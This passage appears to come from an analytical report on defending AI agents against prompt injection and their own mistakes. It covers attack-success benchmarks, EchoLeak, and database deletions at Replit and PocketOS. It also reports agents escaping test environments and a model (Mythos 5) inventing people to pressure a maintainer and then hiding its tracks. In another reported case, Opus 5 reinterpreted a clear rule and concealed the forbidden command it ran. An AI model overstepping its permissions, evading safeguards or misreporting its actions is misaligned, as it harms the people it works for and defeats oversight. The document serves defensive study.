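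The change in how Anthropic ran the tests mattered in its own right. Some Claude models have a separate classifier that looks for requests about hacking, to stop people from misusing the newest models. When it flags a request, an older model, usually Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's injection tests left out this fallback until September.

Injected instructions in coding tasks often look like hacking, so they trigger the safeguard against hacking. In tests with the earlier version of Shade, Opus 4.8 instead answered 95 per cent of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 and 57 per cent of those sent to Opus 5. Opus 4.8 is much easier to hijack than either model, so the safeguard increased the danger from injected instructions. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

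The fallback also makes Fable 5.1 look weaker than it probably is. The stronger Shade had no success in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly, and all its successes in that test came from requests that fell back to the older model. This is the most encouraging result in the September card for supporters of training, but the classifier had already removed the attacks that most resembled hacking, and those may have been the most dangerous. Against Opus 5 and Fable 5, the stronger Shade succeeded directly as well as through the fallback.

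### Whether newer models are safer

Anthropic's models have generally resisted attacks better than the models they directly replaced. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 in all the July tests, and Fable 5.1 matched or beat Fable 5 in all the September ones. But a firm that picks the newest model may get a less resistant one. Sonnet 5 came out before Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, yet it resisted attacks better than either in the coding and browser tests, though Opus 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on the outside benchmark in July.

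An agent's settings can matter as much as the choice of model. In September, Gray Swan discovered that its earlier runs "without thinking" had allowed the newest Claude models to think. After it corrected the mistake, the earlier version of Shade's success rate against Opus 5 in computer use was 0.18 per cent with thinking and 3.57 per cent without. A firm that turns thinking off to save money might make its agent about twenty times easier to hijack in computer use. But thinking doesn't always help, since the stronger version of Shade succeeded slightly more often in the coding test when Opus 5 was thinking.

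According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every reported injection test. Anthropic also warns in the card that the model is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in October that Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheap, fast model, had improved too. Firms often give routine work to cheap models, and in the 2025 generation the smallest Claude model was also the easiest to attack. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, so the September figures describe an older version.

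### Why GPT-Red's gain hardly shows

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against attacks from GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers had a 20.0 per cent chance of beating Sol within 15 attempts, compared with 20.8 per cent for GPT-5.5. Several differences between the two tests could explain why OpenAI's showed a much larger improvement, but nobody has published an experiment that separates their effects.

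OpenAI's sixfold gain is for direct injection, but Gray Swan's attacks are all indirect. OpenAI later reported that GPT-Red's indirect attacks on Sol succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time, while single attempts from Gray Swan's collection succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time. The two tests use different scenarios, so the similarity is partly luck, but it suggests that OpenAI's indirect figure was a better guide to outside attacks than its direct one.

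The baselines in the comparison also differ. OpenAI had been training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's weaker predecessors since GPT-5.3, so GPT-5.5 may already have gained much of the benefit against the kinds of attack in Gray Swan's collection. The stronger GPT-Red could then have helped mostly against attacks that the collection doesn't contain.

Another possibility is that Sol learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks in particular. People wrote the attacks in Gray Swan's competitions, and Gray Swan kept the ones that worked across several models. An automated attacker may keep trying the kinds of attack that have worked for it before and miss others that a person would try. GPT-Red could have missed some of these even though it did far better than people in OpenAI's copy of an earlier contest.

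Anthropic's results are similar. Opus 5 resisted one version of Shade almost completely, but the next version succeeded against it. Both companies' lowest attack success rates come from tests with attackers that the developer or its testers already had. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists 99.79 per cent of indirect attacks, but the useful test would be against attacks that nobody at OpenAI had seen.

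### Attacks outside the laboratory

Injection has also worked against products in ordinary use. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's mail and documents. The attacker only had to send an employee an email. If the employee later asked Copilot a question that led it to read that email, Copilot could send confidential information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. The attack also got past a classifier Microsoft used to detect injections. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

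Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak and, a few months later, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce. Both demonstrations proved that planted text could defeat a real product with its filters on and its list of trusted destinations in place. Neither gives a success rate, because researchers who publish a working attack seldom count their failed attempts.

Estimating how much harm injected instructions do in practice requires knowing how many malicious texts agents read, how often they obey them, and how much damage results when they do. Laboratory tests measure only how often agents obey, and they give attackers unusual advantages. A real attacker usually doesn't know what else is in the agent's prompt, and every failed attempt risks alerting somebody. Both disadvantages should make real rates of obedience lower than those in the tests.

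However, few reports of real losses would be weak evidence that losses are rare. The competition required attacks to leave no trace in the agent's reply, and participants managed this thousands of times. If the office assistant reports that it has paid all of last week's invoices, the manager has no reason to check, and the firm may not discover the loss until Marsh Print asks for its money.

### What each view can claim

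The attack success rate a firm can tolerate depends on how much an attacker stands to gain. Suppose each tampered invoice costs a criminal £2 to prepare and send, and each success brings in £1,840. The fraud is profitable if more than about 0.11 per cent of attempts (2/1,840) succeed. On Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attempt succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.1 per cent of the time against Fable 5.1. If those rates applied to the firm's mailbox, the criminal would make an average of about £55 per invoice against Sol and lose a little money on each one against Fable 5.1.

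Supporters of training can fairly credit it with this difference. The models faced the same kind of attack, mostly without extra protection, and the difference is large enough to change which crimes are worth attempting. But supporters can't yet claim that a low rate will last. Opus 5's rate in the coding test held for less than six weeks, until a better attacker arrived, and a firm that had set its assistant's permissions based on the July figure would have had no warning. Fable 5.1's clean record in the requests it answered itself may prove the exception, once attackers have had time to practise on it.

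The evidence for a second judge is stronger than in earlier tests, where there was almost nothing for it to catch. Auto mode stopped every attack that had hijacked Mythos 5 in the browser, and the probes alone cut the stronger Shade's success rate against Opus 5 by four-fifths. But Anthropic didn't report results for the full auto mode against the stronger Shade, so we don't know how many of the remaining attacks the approval classifier would have blocked. In the browser tests, nobody reported attacks designed specifically to beat it.

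These figures support the premise of the case for runtime limits, but they don't show that the limits work, because none of the tests measured a payment cap or a list of approved accounts. The figures do support a way of combining the views. If the criminal could take the whole £40,000 in the firm's account, the fraud would be profitable at any success rate above 0.005 per cent, and no test described here is large enough to show that a model's rate is below that. A daily cap of £4,000 raises the threshold to 0.05 per cent, so the firm can tolerate a model that fails ten times as often.

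## How often agents do damage with no attacker involved

If training eventually made agents ignore every planted instruction, the Monday fraud would fail, but Tuesday's deletion would still happen, because the only instruction behind it came from the manager. The firm's need for runtime limits would then depend on how often agents do serious damage while working only for their user. Accident reports give the most detail about this, but often from only one side.

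### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's agent, which builds programs from plain-English requests. He had declared a freeze on code changes, and Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes his instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The agent then ran a database command without permission and deleted live records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

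Lemkin asked the agent why. In its reply, reproduced by 80 Level, the agent said that the database had appeared empty, that it "panicked", and that it thought the command was "safe" because a database tool had reported no changes. So the agent knew about the freeze but supposedly thought this command wouldn't alter anything. The reply doesn't explain why the database looked empty before the command ran.

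Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion Lemkin reported. Fortune (2025) quotes him saying that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database. The agent should have been able to change only a test copy. Replit then began separating the two databases automatically, and it now tells users in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the production one. That limit would have prevented the loss however the agent interpreted the freeze, which seems to have existed only as text for the model to read.

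How the agent interpreted the situation is much less certain, because the only evidence is what it wrote when Lemkin questioned it. A model asked to explain an action produces a plausible explanation, which may not describe what led to the action. The agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback to an earlier version wouldn't work, and Lemkin then recovered the data. The Stack (2025), which takes a more sceptical view of Lemkin's story, points out that Replit had documented the rollback function.

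### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes an incident on a Friday afternoon in April 2026. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy used for testing. It came across a credential that didn't match and, though nobody had asked it to delete anything, decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's data.

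The agent found a Railway credential in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that credential to add and remove web domains, but it worked for everything in the account. One nine-second call deleted the production database and the backups stored on the same volume. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms the call, the credential's full access and the immediate deletion. The two sides disagree about who was at fault for the credential. Crane complains that every Railway credential has full access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, but concedes that Railway's set-up process made the broadest one the easiest to create. A credential restricted to web domains would have stopped the deletion, and a delay would have made it reversible.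 Railway already gave customers who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to change their minds, but it didn't apply that delay to calls made by software. It has since extended the delay to those calls.

Crane wrote the post about 30 hours after the deletion, when PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old. Customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway had restored the deleted data, apparently in full, by 27 April.

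Crane presents the agent's explanation as a confession that it broke every safety rule it had. One of the rules it quoted forbids destructive git commands, which act on a project's version history, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the agent could have destroyed the database without breaking the letter of that rule. The rule against guessing did apply. Crane concludes that instructions in a prompt are "advisory, not enforcing", and that service providers have to build enforcement into their services.

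### The copy that led back to the original

The evidence is weakest for the reported loss of 48,000 files in September 2026. It comes from one developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* calls the deletion alleged, and Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, notes that nobody has independently confirmed its extent.

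InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) says a developer asked Claude Code to copy the necessary files, repair and test the copies, and leave the live files alone. According to the developer, the work was on software for analysing past prices of stock options. Ten of the eleven jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", the copy used for testing. An existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to clear out the old mirror first.

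The old mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to another place on the disk, in this case the live project. The script followed them and deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. By the developer's count, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and 48,218 to the live project. The script also damaged the local version history, and the developer had no current copy elsewhere. When the script had finished, the agent told the developer to stop and read, because it had broken something.

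If the story is accurate, the agent understood the request and meant to protect the live files, but was wrong about where they were. A sandbox that let the script change only the mirror would have stopped the damage if it checked where each folder really led. A rule that only compared folder names might have failed, because the live files appeared under names inside the mirror. Antipov adds that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work on Windows without a component that runs Linux. A person watching the screen would have been little help, because the script was processing more than 500 files a second.

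Two August reports from Tom's Hardware describe agents deleting developers' home directories, the folders that hold most of a user's own files. In *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook the directory for a temporary backup. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* suggests that an automatic switch to the older Opus 4.8 may have contributed. The same fallback made Anthropic's newer models easier to hijack in the September tests.

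### What the accidents imply about limits

The three main accidents all involved access that the task didn't require. The Replit agent could change a live database from a development environment, the PocketOS agent could use a credential meant for another job, and the script at the options project could reach files it was instructed to leave alone. Neither tracking the source of data nor perfect resistance to injection would have prevented any of these accidents, since no outsider wrote anything that the agents acted on.

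These accidents don't show that agents are more careless than staff, because nobody has published a comparable accident rate for people doing the same work. A new employee with the same access might also have deleted the wrong volume. A sceptic can blame poor computer administration, as many Reddit users did when they criticised the developer who lost the 48,000 files for having no proper backup. But the remedies for poor administration (separate databases, narrow credentials, copies stored elsewhere) are also limits that hold regardless of what the agent decides.

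Supporters of training can argue more convincingly that models are improving. Opus 4.6 was already an old model by the autumn, and the Replit accident had happened more than a year earlier. If newer models rarely take drastic steps that nobody requested, the case for limits on honest agents weakens each year.

### Reckless actions and ignored restrictions

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 for this kind of behaviour before releasing it in July 2026. In an automated audit, one model invented a situation, played the user and supplied the tools while the tested model worked on the task. Another model then scored the tested model's conduct on several dozen measures. Each tested model went through about 3,200 sessions.

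Opus 5 did much better than its predecessors on reckless tool use, which Anthropic defines as consequential actions that go beyond the request and could be hard to reverse. It was no better than Opus 4.8, and slightly worse than Mythos 5, at following appropriate constraints that the user or operator had spelled out in the prompt. It scored at least as well as the models Anthropic compared it with on a narrower measure of whether a model proceeds without a human approval that the rules require.

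These are average severity scores, so a firm can't convert them into a number of accidents per year. Anthropic also chose many of the situations because they were likely to provoke bad behaviour, and some continue real sessions in which a model had acted destructively. The scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing models. They suggest that training has made Claude less likely to do something drastic on its own initiative but no more likely to obey a written restriction, which is what a firm relies on when it protects its bookkeeping with a sentence in the prompt.

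Anthropic does give one rate from use inside the company. Its monitoring found Opus 5, or earlier versions of it, trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions. A completion is a single output of the model, and an agent may need hundreds of them for one task. If a task takes 200 completions and each independently has a 0.01 per cent chance of such an attempt, the chance of at least one during the task is

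1 − (1 − 0.0001)^200 ≈ 2 per cent

The true figure is probably lower, because 0.01 per cent is an upper limit and such attempts are likely to cluster in the same tasks. Many attempts also fail or do no harm. But any attempts that the monitoring missed would push the figure up.

OpenAI's rates of unintended harm, given earlier, are much higher (18.8 per cent of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, without a confirmation policy) because they come from whole tasks in workplaces designed to confuse the agent. To use these rates, the small firm would have to know how often its own requests are that confusing. Suppose the manager makes 1,000 requests a year and ten are that confusing. Sol would then cause nearly two accidents a year, and Astra about one every three years. Astra's rate is a great improvement, but one accident every three years is still far too many if it deletes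 five years of tax records.

### When the request leaves something out

An agent can do harm by filling a gap in a request with the wrong assumption. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested for this with ToolEmu, in which a language model imitates the tools so that an agent's dangerous mistakes have no real consequences. The test had 144 cases covering 36 tools, and many of the requests omitted details that the agent needed to act safely. Even the safest agent failed in 23.9 per cent of cases, according to an automated evaluator. Those agents ran on 2023 models, so the figure is now of historical interest.

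In the study of permission checks by Yang and colleagues, described earlier, the agents stopped overstepping once the request stated the limits, which shows how much that gap matters.

That result supports the view that the problem is mostly one of communication. Its practical use is limited, though, because users often don't realise what they have left out. The manager who wrote "clear out the old accounts" thought it was obvious which accounts to clear, so an agent would have to notice the ambiguity and ask.

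Anthropic's review of Opus 5's training found that the model often did more than the user wanted without asking first, especially when coding, where it added repairs, tests and new files. Automated tools summarised about 1.5 million training episodes for the review, and Claude models read roughly 400 of them in full. In one session, the user asked only for an explanation of how a feature worked. The model found a bug, considered whether to ask before fixing it, and fixed it without asking. It then told the user what it had done and offered to undo it.

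In every episode that a model read in full, Opus 5 disclosed its additions, though sometimes only in part. Disclosure is usually enough for a change to program code, because the programmer can reverse it. Making unrequested changes and disclosing them afterward would be much more dangerous in the office assistant, which could find a duplicate invoice folder while explaining the filing system and remove it. Some outside users who tried Opus 5 before its release complained instead that it did less than they had asked. Training a model simply to be more cautious would make that complaint more common.

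### Where misreading ends and disregard begins

An agent misreads an instruction if it acts on a false belief about what the user wants or what the action will do. It knowingly disregards an instruction if it recognises that the instruction forbids the action and acts anyway. The incident with the 48,000 files was clearly a misreading, if the developer's account is right. The PocketOS incident is harder to classify because the agent was mistaken about which data the deletion would affect, but it also used a credential that nobody had given it for the task, and we know its reasons only from an explanation written afterwards.

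Two cases in Anthropic's system card have better evidence, because the model wrote down its reasoning before it acted. In one, from a session of the automated audit, Opus 5 received a reminder that deleting data required the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn of the conversation, and that earlier approvals didn't carry over. The model restated the requirement, then decided that the user's earlier request to "clean up the batch" already counted as confirmation, and deleted 120 jobs.

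The other case happened during Anthropic's internal use of a nearly finished version of Opus 5. The model needed a web page that its approved tools couldn't open. Its instructions clearly forbade fetching pages with ordinary system commands and required it to tell the user and suggest alternatives instead. In its reasoning, the model first called the rule "unambiguous", then argued that reading it that way would make the restriction "absurd" and found a narrower interpretation that allowed the command. It fetched the page and didn't tell the user.

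The model started with the correct interpretation and abandoned it only because it stood in the way of the task. That makes this hard to call a misreading, even an extreme one, although the model did end up with an interpretation that allowed the action. The model left the command out of its answer, which it would have had no reason to do if it had taken the command to be permitted. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. The output included descriptions of the action as "deceptive" and "dishonest", along with speculation about how a grader would see it. Such translations can be wrong, so they add only modest support.

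Clearer instructions and more questions help an agent that has misunderstood, as Yang and colleagues found, but they do little for an agent that understood a clear rule and found a reason not to follow it. A longer rule may only give that agent more words to reinterpret. A limit in ordinary software works the same way in both cases, unless the agent finds a way around it. If Anthropic's software had blocked web access from system commands, the model's theory about the rule's purpose would have made no difference.

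### Tests that spilled into the real world

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers discovered that agents under test had acted on real systems belonging to other people. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists the disclosures:

- On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a test.
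- Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems. One had gone unnoticed for months.
- On 5 August, Meta said that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached an outside company's systems during a security test.
- A few days after that, researchers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had left its test environment to look up answers.

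The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is the only one of these organisations for which there is a clear denominator. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge inside a simulated network. In ten of the runs, the agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. The report's totals give this breakdown:

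| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Separate actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. An agent also left instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and obey them, which is prompt injection. No attacker had directed it to do this, so developers can't treat prompt injection and agents' own misbehaviour as entirely separate problems.

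AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Its staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the unauthorised activity had begun three days earlier. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the runs, and staff discovered the activity only because general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving the research systems.

The rate for Mythos 5, 9 runs in 43 or 21 per cent, is a poor guide to other settings. It should be far lower for an assistant that pays a firm's bills, for example. In these runs, AISI had switched off safeguards against hacking, given the agents access to the open internet, and asked them to hack something. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort.

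It is hard to tell whether the agents misread their task. AISI hadn't told them what not to do on the internet because it didn't think models trained to behave well needed such instructions. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended scope, so it might have taken the whole internet to be part of the exercise. But Mythos 5 also acted this way in runs where it had everything it needed. When someone publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which suggests that it expected a real objection, or at least was playing against an opponent who would object.

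In August, AISI couldn't say when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional test. AISI's analysis up to then had found evidence of both. On that evidence, the actions could have come from misreading, knowing disregard or some of each.

AISI now plans to restrict what agents in these tests can reach on the internet, as it already did in its other evaluations, and to monitor runs in progress. Although nobody had injected anything in these tests, AISI's general advice matches the third view. It says that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

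### Why 188 accidents give no rate

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by the data security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Such accidents therefore aren't confined to a few famous examples, but a firm can't work out how likely one is without also knowing the number of tasks in which one could have happened. If agents had carried out 10 million such tasks, the rate would be about one accident in 53,000 tasks, while 10 billion tasks would make it one in 53 million. Nobody outside the companies that run the agents knows which rate is closer to the true one.

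We also don't know what share of accidents becomes public. A deleted database is hard to overlook, and dramatic stories spread. The post about the 48,000 files drew more than 1,400 replies in five days, according to InternetUA. When an assistant archives the wrong customer's file, the mistake attracts no public attention, and even the manager may not notice. Companies also have little reason to publicise their mistakes. A count of public reports is therefore too low, possibly by a large factor.

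Other errors make the count too high. In May 2026 a user of Railway's own agent posted a complaint, *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026), with screenshots of the conversation. Railway's support bot replied that the screenshots showed the changes as discarded, so the deletion had never taken effect. A researcher collecting such posts would have to decide whether to believe the user or the bot. A count of permanent losses would also depend on its date, since it would have included PocketOS on 25 April but not two days later.

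Counts of accidents can't be compared with counts of attacks. A successful injection may leave no trace in the agent's reply, while someone usually discovers a mistaken deletion when they look for the file. A collection of incidents could therefore contain more accidents than attacks just because accidents are easier to notice.

To get a useful accident rate, companies that run agents would need to count the payments, deletions and disclosures their agents attempted, and how many of those someone later had to reverse or wished they could. A bank with thousands of assistants could collect enough cases within weeks, but a small firm might wait years for its first. The small firm therefore has to decide what its assistant may delete without knowing its own rate.

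## Where runtime limits fail and what they cost

A firm that can't measure its own accident rate might set strict limits and accept the inconvenience, but critics reply that strict rules block legitimate work, loose ones let harm through, and no setting avoids both. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) make the most general version of this criticism in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. Neither opposes limits as such, and Bagdasarian co-wrote the design, now in use at Google, that has a model write rules for each request.

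### Why the source of a text does not settle whether to act on it

The instruction hierarchy and source tracking both sort text by where it came from, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue is the wrong test. In their example, an email asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The agent should act on the email only if that is true, but a true claim and a false one can come from the same kind of sender in the same words. A defence that stops outside text from influencing payments will block the false claim, but it will also ignore the real approval. Agents also rely on skill files, stored memories and messages from other agents, whose purpose is to instruct them.

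The alternative they propose is contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. According to this theory, information is not simply private or public. Passing it on is appropriate if doing so fits the norms of the setting. A doctor may describe a patient's illness to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Each norm has five parameters, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend from disclosures to actions of any kind. For the Monday payment, they would be roughly these:

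| Parameter | In the Monday payment |
|---|---|
| Sender | Whoever is really asking for the money: Marsh Print or the attacker |
| Receiver | The holder of the account that gets it |
| Subject | The people whose interests are at stake: the firm and its printer |
| Information type (for an agent, the kind of action) | A payment of £1,840 |
| Transmission principle (the condition that makes it permissible) | The manager asked the assistant to pay last week's genuine invoices |

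The source of the text is at most one of the five parameters, and the agent often can't verify even that. An attacker only needs to falsify one parameter in a way that makes the action seem appropriate. Even an agent that gets all five right still has to judge whether the action is legitimate. An email may say that an important client has been waiting since Monday and might leave, which would be a good reason to reply quickly if true, but an attacker could make the same claim to manipulate the agent.

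### Why some errors are unavoidable

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a small theorem about this. Imagine two situations. In one, Marsh Print has really moved to account 9026. In the other, a fraudster has put that number on the invoice. Suppose that everything the agent can observe, including the result of every check available to it, is the same in both. If p is the probability that the agent pays when it observes this, then

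chance of paying the fraudster + chance of refusing the honest supplier = p + (1 − p) = 1

A rule that always refuses has p = 0, so it never pays the fraudster or the honest supplier. A model that pays 30 per cent of the time loses money in 30 per cent of the fraudulent cases and leaves the supplier unpaid in 70 per cent of the honest ones. Whatever p is, at least one of these error rates is 50 per cent or more.

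The proof holds whether a fixed rule, a trained model, an approval classifier or a tired bookkeeper sets p, so it is not an argument for training over runtime limits.

The theorem also applies only if two such situations exist, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say plainly that it doesn't show they exist in every deployment. A better check can remove the ambiguity, as when the bookkeeper rings Marsh Print on a known number. They also claim that attackers can invent an unlimited range of false contexts while each check covers only some of them, so fully autonomous agents will meet this ambiguity more and more often. This prediction is more convincing for a general-purpose assistant than for one that only pays invoices.

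The theorem is about the number of errors and leaves out how serious each one is. Refusing an honest supplier usually means a phone call and a short delay, while paying the fraudster loses £1,840, so a firm can sensibly choose p = 0 for accounts it hasn't verified. A daily cap avoids the problem in another way, by limiting the loss from a wrong guess without trying to tell honest invoices from false ones. The theorem therefore rules out stopping every fraud without ever obstructing honest work, but it is a much weaker objection to caps, or to rules that check a record the attacker can't change.

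### The same criticism applied to trained models

The same paper's experiments count more against trained models than against rules. The user of an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wanted only to read mail and had not authorised any replies. An attacking model wrote emails that falsely implied the user's consent, and revised them after each failure. It got the assistant to send a message in 96.7 per cent of 150 scenarios, with up to 45 tries in each. Unrevised emails succeeded in 0.67 per cent. The best revised emails also worked, unchanged, on 63.3 per cent of attempts against GPT-5.4 and 92.6 per cent against Gemini 3 Pro.

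All these models now have successors, and the assistant's instructions told it to send mail when appropriate without asking the user first. Still, the result weakens the case for relying on judgement alone. A rule derived from the request would have stopped every one of these attacks, because writing a summary doesn't require sending anything.

Training against injection can even worsen this kind of judgement. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Llama 3.3 with a version given Meta-SecAlign's training. When the user had authorised only reading, the ordinary model sent an email in about half of the cases, and the trained version did so in 85 to 88 per cent. In a separate test that asked both models to report suspicious mail, the ordinary model flagged 89.8 per cent of the injections and the trained version flagged 54.6 per cent. These results come from one open model whose training targeted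 simpler attacks, so they don't show that the large developers' methods have the same effect.

Agents also exceeded their authority even when no attacker was involved. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's message combined a request that the agent was authorised to carry out with one that it wasn't, such as a request to confirm a deal with an outside company. GPT-5.2 acted on the unauthorised request in 65 per cent of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. When the user added that outside communication needed approval, the rate fell to 12 per cent for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two models. A rule in software, rather than a sentence in the prompt, would have stopped the remaining 12 per cent as well.

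The agents also learned from experience what their user had delegated. Without earlier requests to go by, three models carried out 30 to 36 per cent of requests outside their scope. After a history of legitimate requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 7.0 per cent and the other two about 24 per cent. A fixed rule can't improve in this way. However, the two researchers foresee a danger that attackers could gradually persuade agents that learn from their history to accept a wider scope, and a fixed rule avoids that danger.

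### Harm inside the rules

A limit stops only the actions it forbids. The payment rule set out earlier lets the harness pay any registered supplier up to £2,500 without asking anybody. If the tampered invoice had kept Marsh Print's real account number and raised the amount from £1,840 to £2,400, the harness would have paid it. The harness would also pay the same invoice twice if the assistant lost track of the first payment.

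The daily cap is weaker than it looks for the same reason. It limits the loss to £4,000 a day, so the most the firm can lose is £4,000 times the number of days before someone notices. An attacker who takes the full £4,000 each day could empty a £40,000 account in ten days. The cap limits the total loss effectively if the bookkeeper reads the bank statement every evening, but it only slows the theft if the manager reads it once a month.

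An agent can do harm without breaking its runtime limits. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, found this when they ran published defences on three benchmarks with GPT-4o. One of the defences, IsolateGPT, fixes its plan before it reads outside data and refuses calls that aren't in the plan. In one case, a user asked for a refund of 10.00 to a friend, and the plan allowed the agent to read recent transactions and then send money. An instruction planted in the transactions made the agent send 100.00 to the attacker, using the permitted tools in the permitted order.

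The researchers then rewrote AgentDojo's attacks to rely, where possible, on tools the user's own task needed. The attacks' success rate rose from 0.48 to 1.91 per cent against IsolateGPT and from 0.95 to 1.90 per cent against CaMeL. They tested CaMeL without the policies that a developer would write by hand. Attackers who know about a limit can work inside it, but the two systems still stopped about 98 per cent of the rewritten attacks. These attacks were fairly simple, and the researchers expect better ones to succeed more often.

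### Rules that are missing, too broad or badly written

The same evaluation provides the clearest evidence on who should write the rules. With handwritten rules, Progent let through none of the attacks on AgentDojo or on a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench. With rules written by a language model, it let through 2.7 per cent on AgentDojo and 6.3 per cent on Agent Security Bench. In one failure, a user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The model carefully limited which file the agent could read, but its rule for sending money didn't restrict the payee, and the attacker's text in the bill supplied one.

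The Monday fraud would have passed the same rule. A person who works with payments would probably think of the payee first, but the zero for hand-written rules is a generous estimate of what people achieve. Ji, Wang and colleagues note that those rules contained a great deal of prior knowledge about the tests, and a firm writing rules for its own office doesn't know which attacks are coming.

Correct rules can also fail because of the software that enforces them. In one of the CaMeL runs, an attacker's text reached the privileged model by an indirect route the design had overlooked, and the agent booked a hotel nobody had asked for. The old requirement that people be able to verify a reference monitor completely is easy to meet for a cap written in a few lines of code, but much harder for an interpreter that has to track every value in a program.

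Users tend to write rules that are too broad. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had given standing permission for every command that begins with "python", which lets the agent run programs that can do nearly anything. One user's settings always allowed the agent to start another agent with its safeguards off. A small firm's office manager is unlikely to be more careful than OpenAI's staff.

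Agents sometimes set the permissions of other agents. OpenAI describes a simulated session in which a user asked GPT-6 Astra for an hourly helper that would repair failing tests and merge the results under certain conditions. Astra gave the helper every available action in the connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions, although nobody had asked for that. When a firm lets one agent configure another, the limits are set by the same kind of judgement they were supposed to contain.

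### Limits that users switch off

In OpenAI's illustrative figures, manual approval would have interrupted the user for 720 of 10,000 actions. Many of these actions are mundane, such as fetching a web page or running a short script. Trębacz and colleagues write that approval friction "harms security" because users respond by switching to a mode called Full Access, in which the sandbox no longer blocks anything.

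A test of a limit usually measures how much harm it stops while it is on. The protection a firm gets is that figure multiplied by the share of work done with the limit on. Suppose a strict limit stops 99 per cent of harmful actions but half the staff disable it, while a looser one stops 90 per cent and only one person in twenty disables it. If the staff who disable a limit are otherwise like those who keep it, the strict limit stops 49.5 per cent of the harm and the looser one 85.5 per cent. This is the best practical argument for letting a model review the exceptions, as Codex's Auto-review does. With Auto-review, sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often than under manual approval.

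A firm can also prevent users from turning off a limit. The bank can enforce the cap, or an administrator can set it where neither the manager nor the assistant can change it. This works well when legitimate work seldom reaches the limit. When legitimate work reaches it every day, people find other ways to get the work done, and rules that apply only to the assistant don't protect a manager who pays urgent bills by hand.

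### What agents do when a limit stops them

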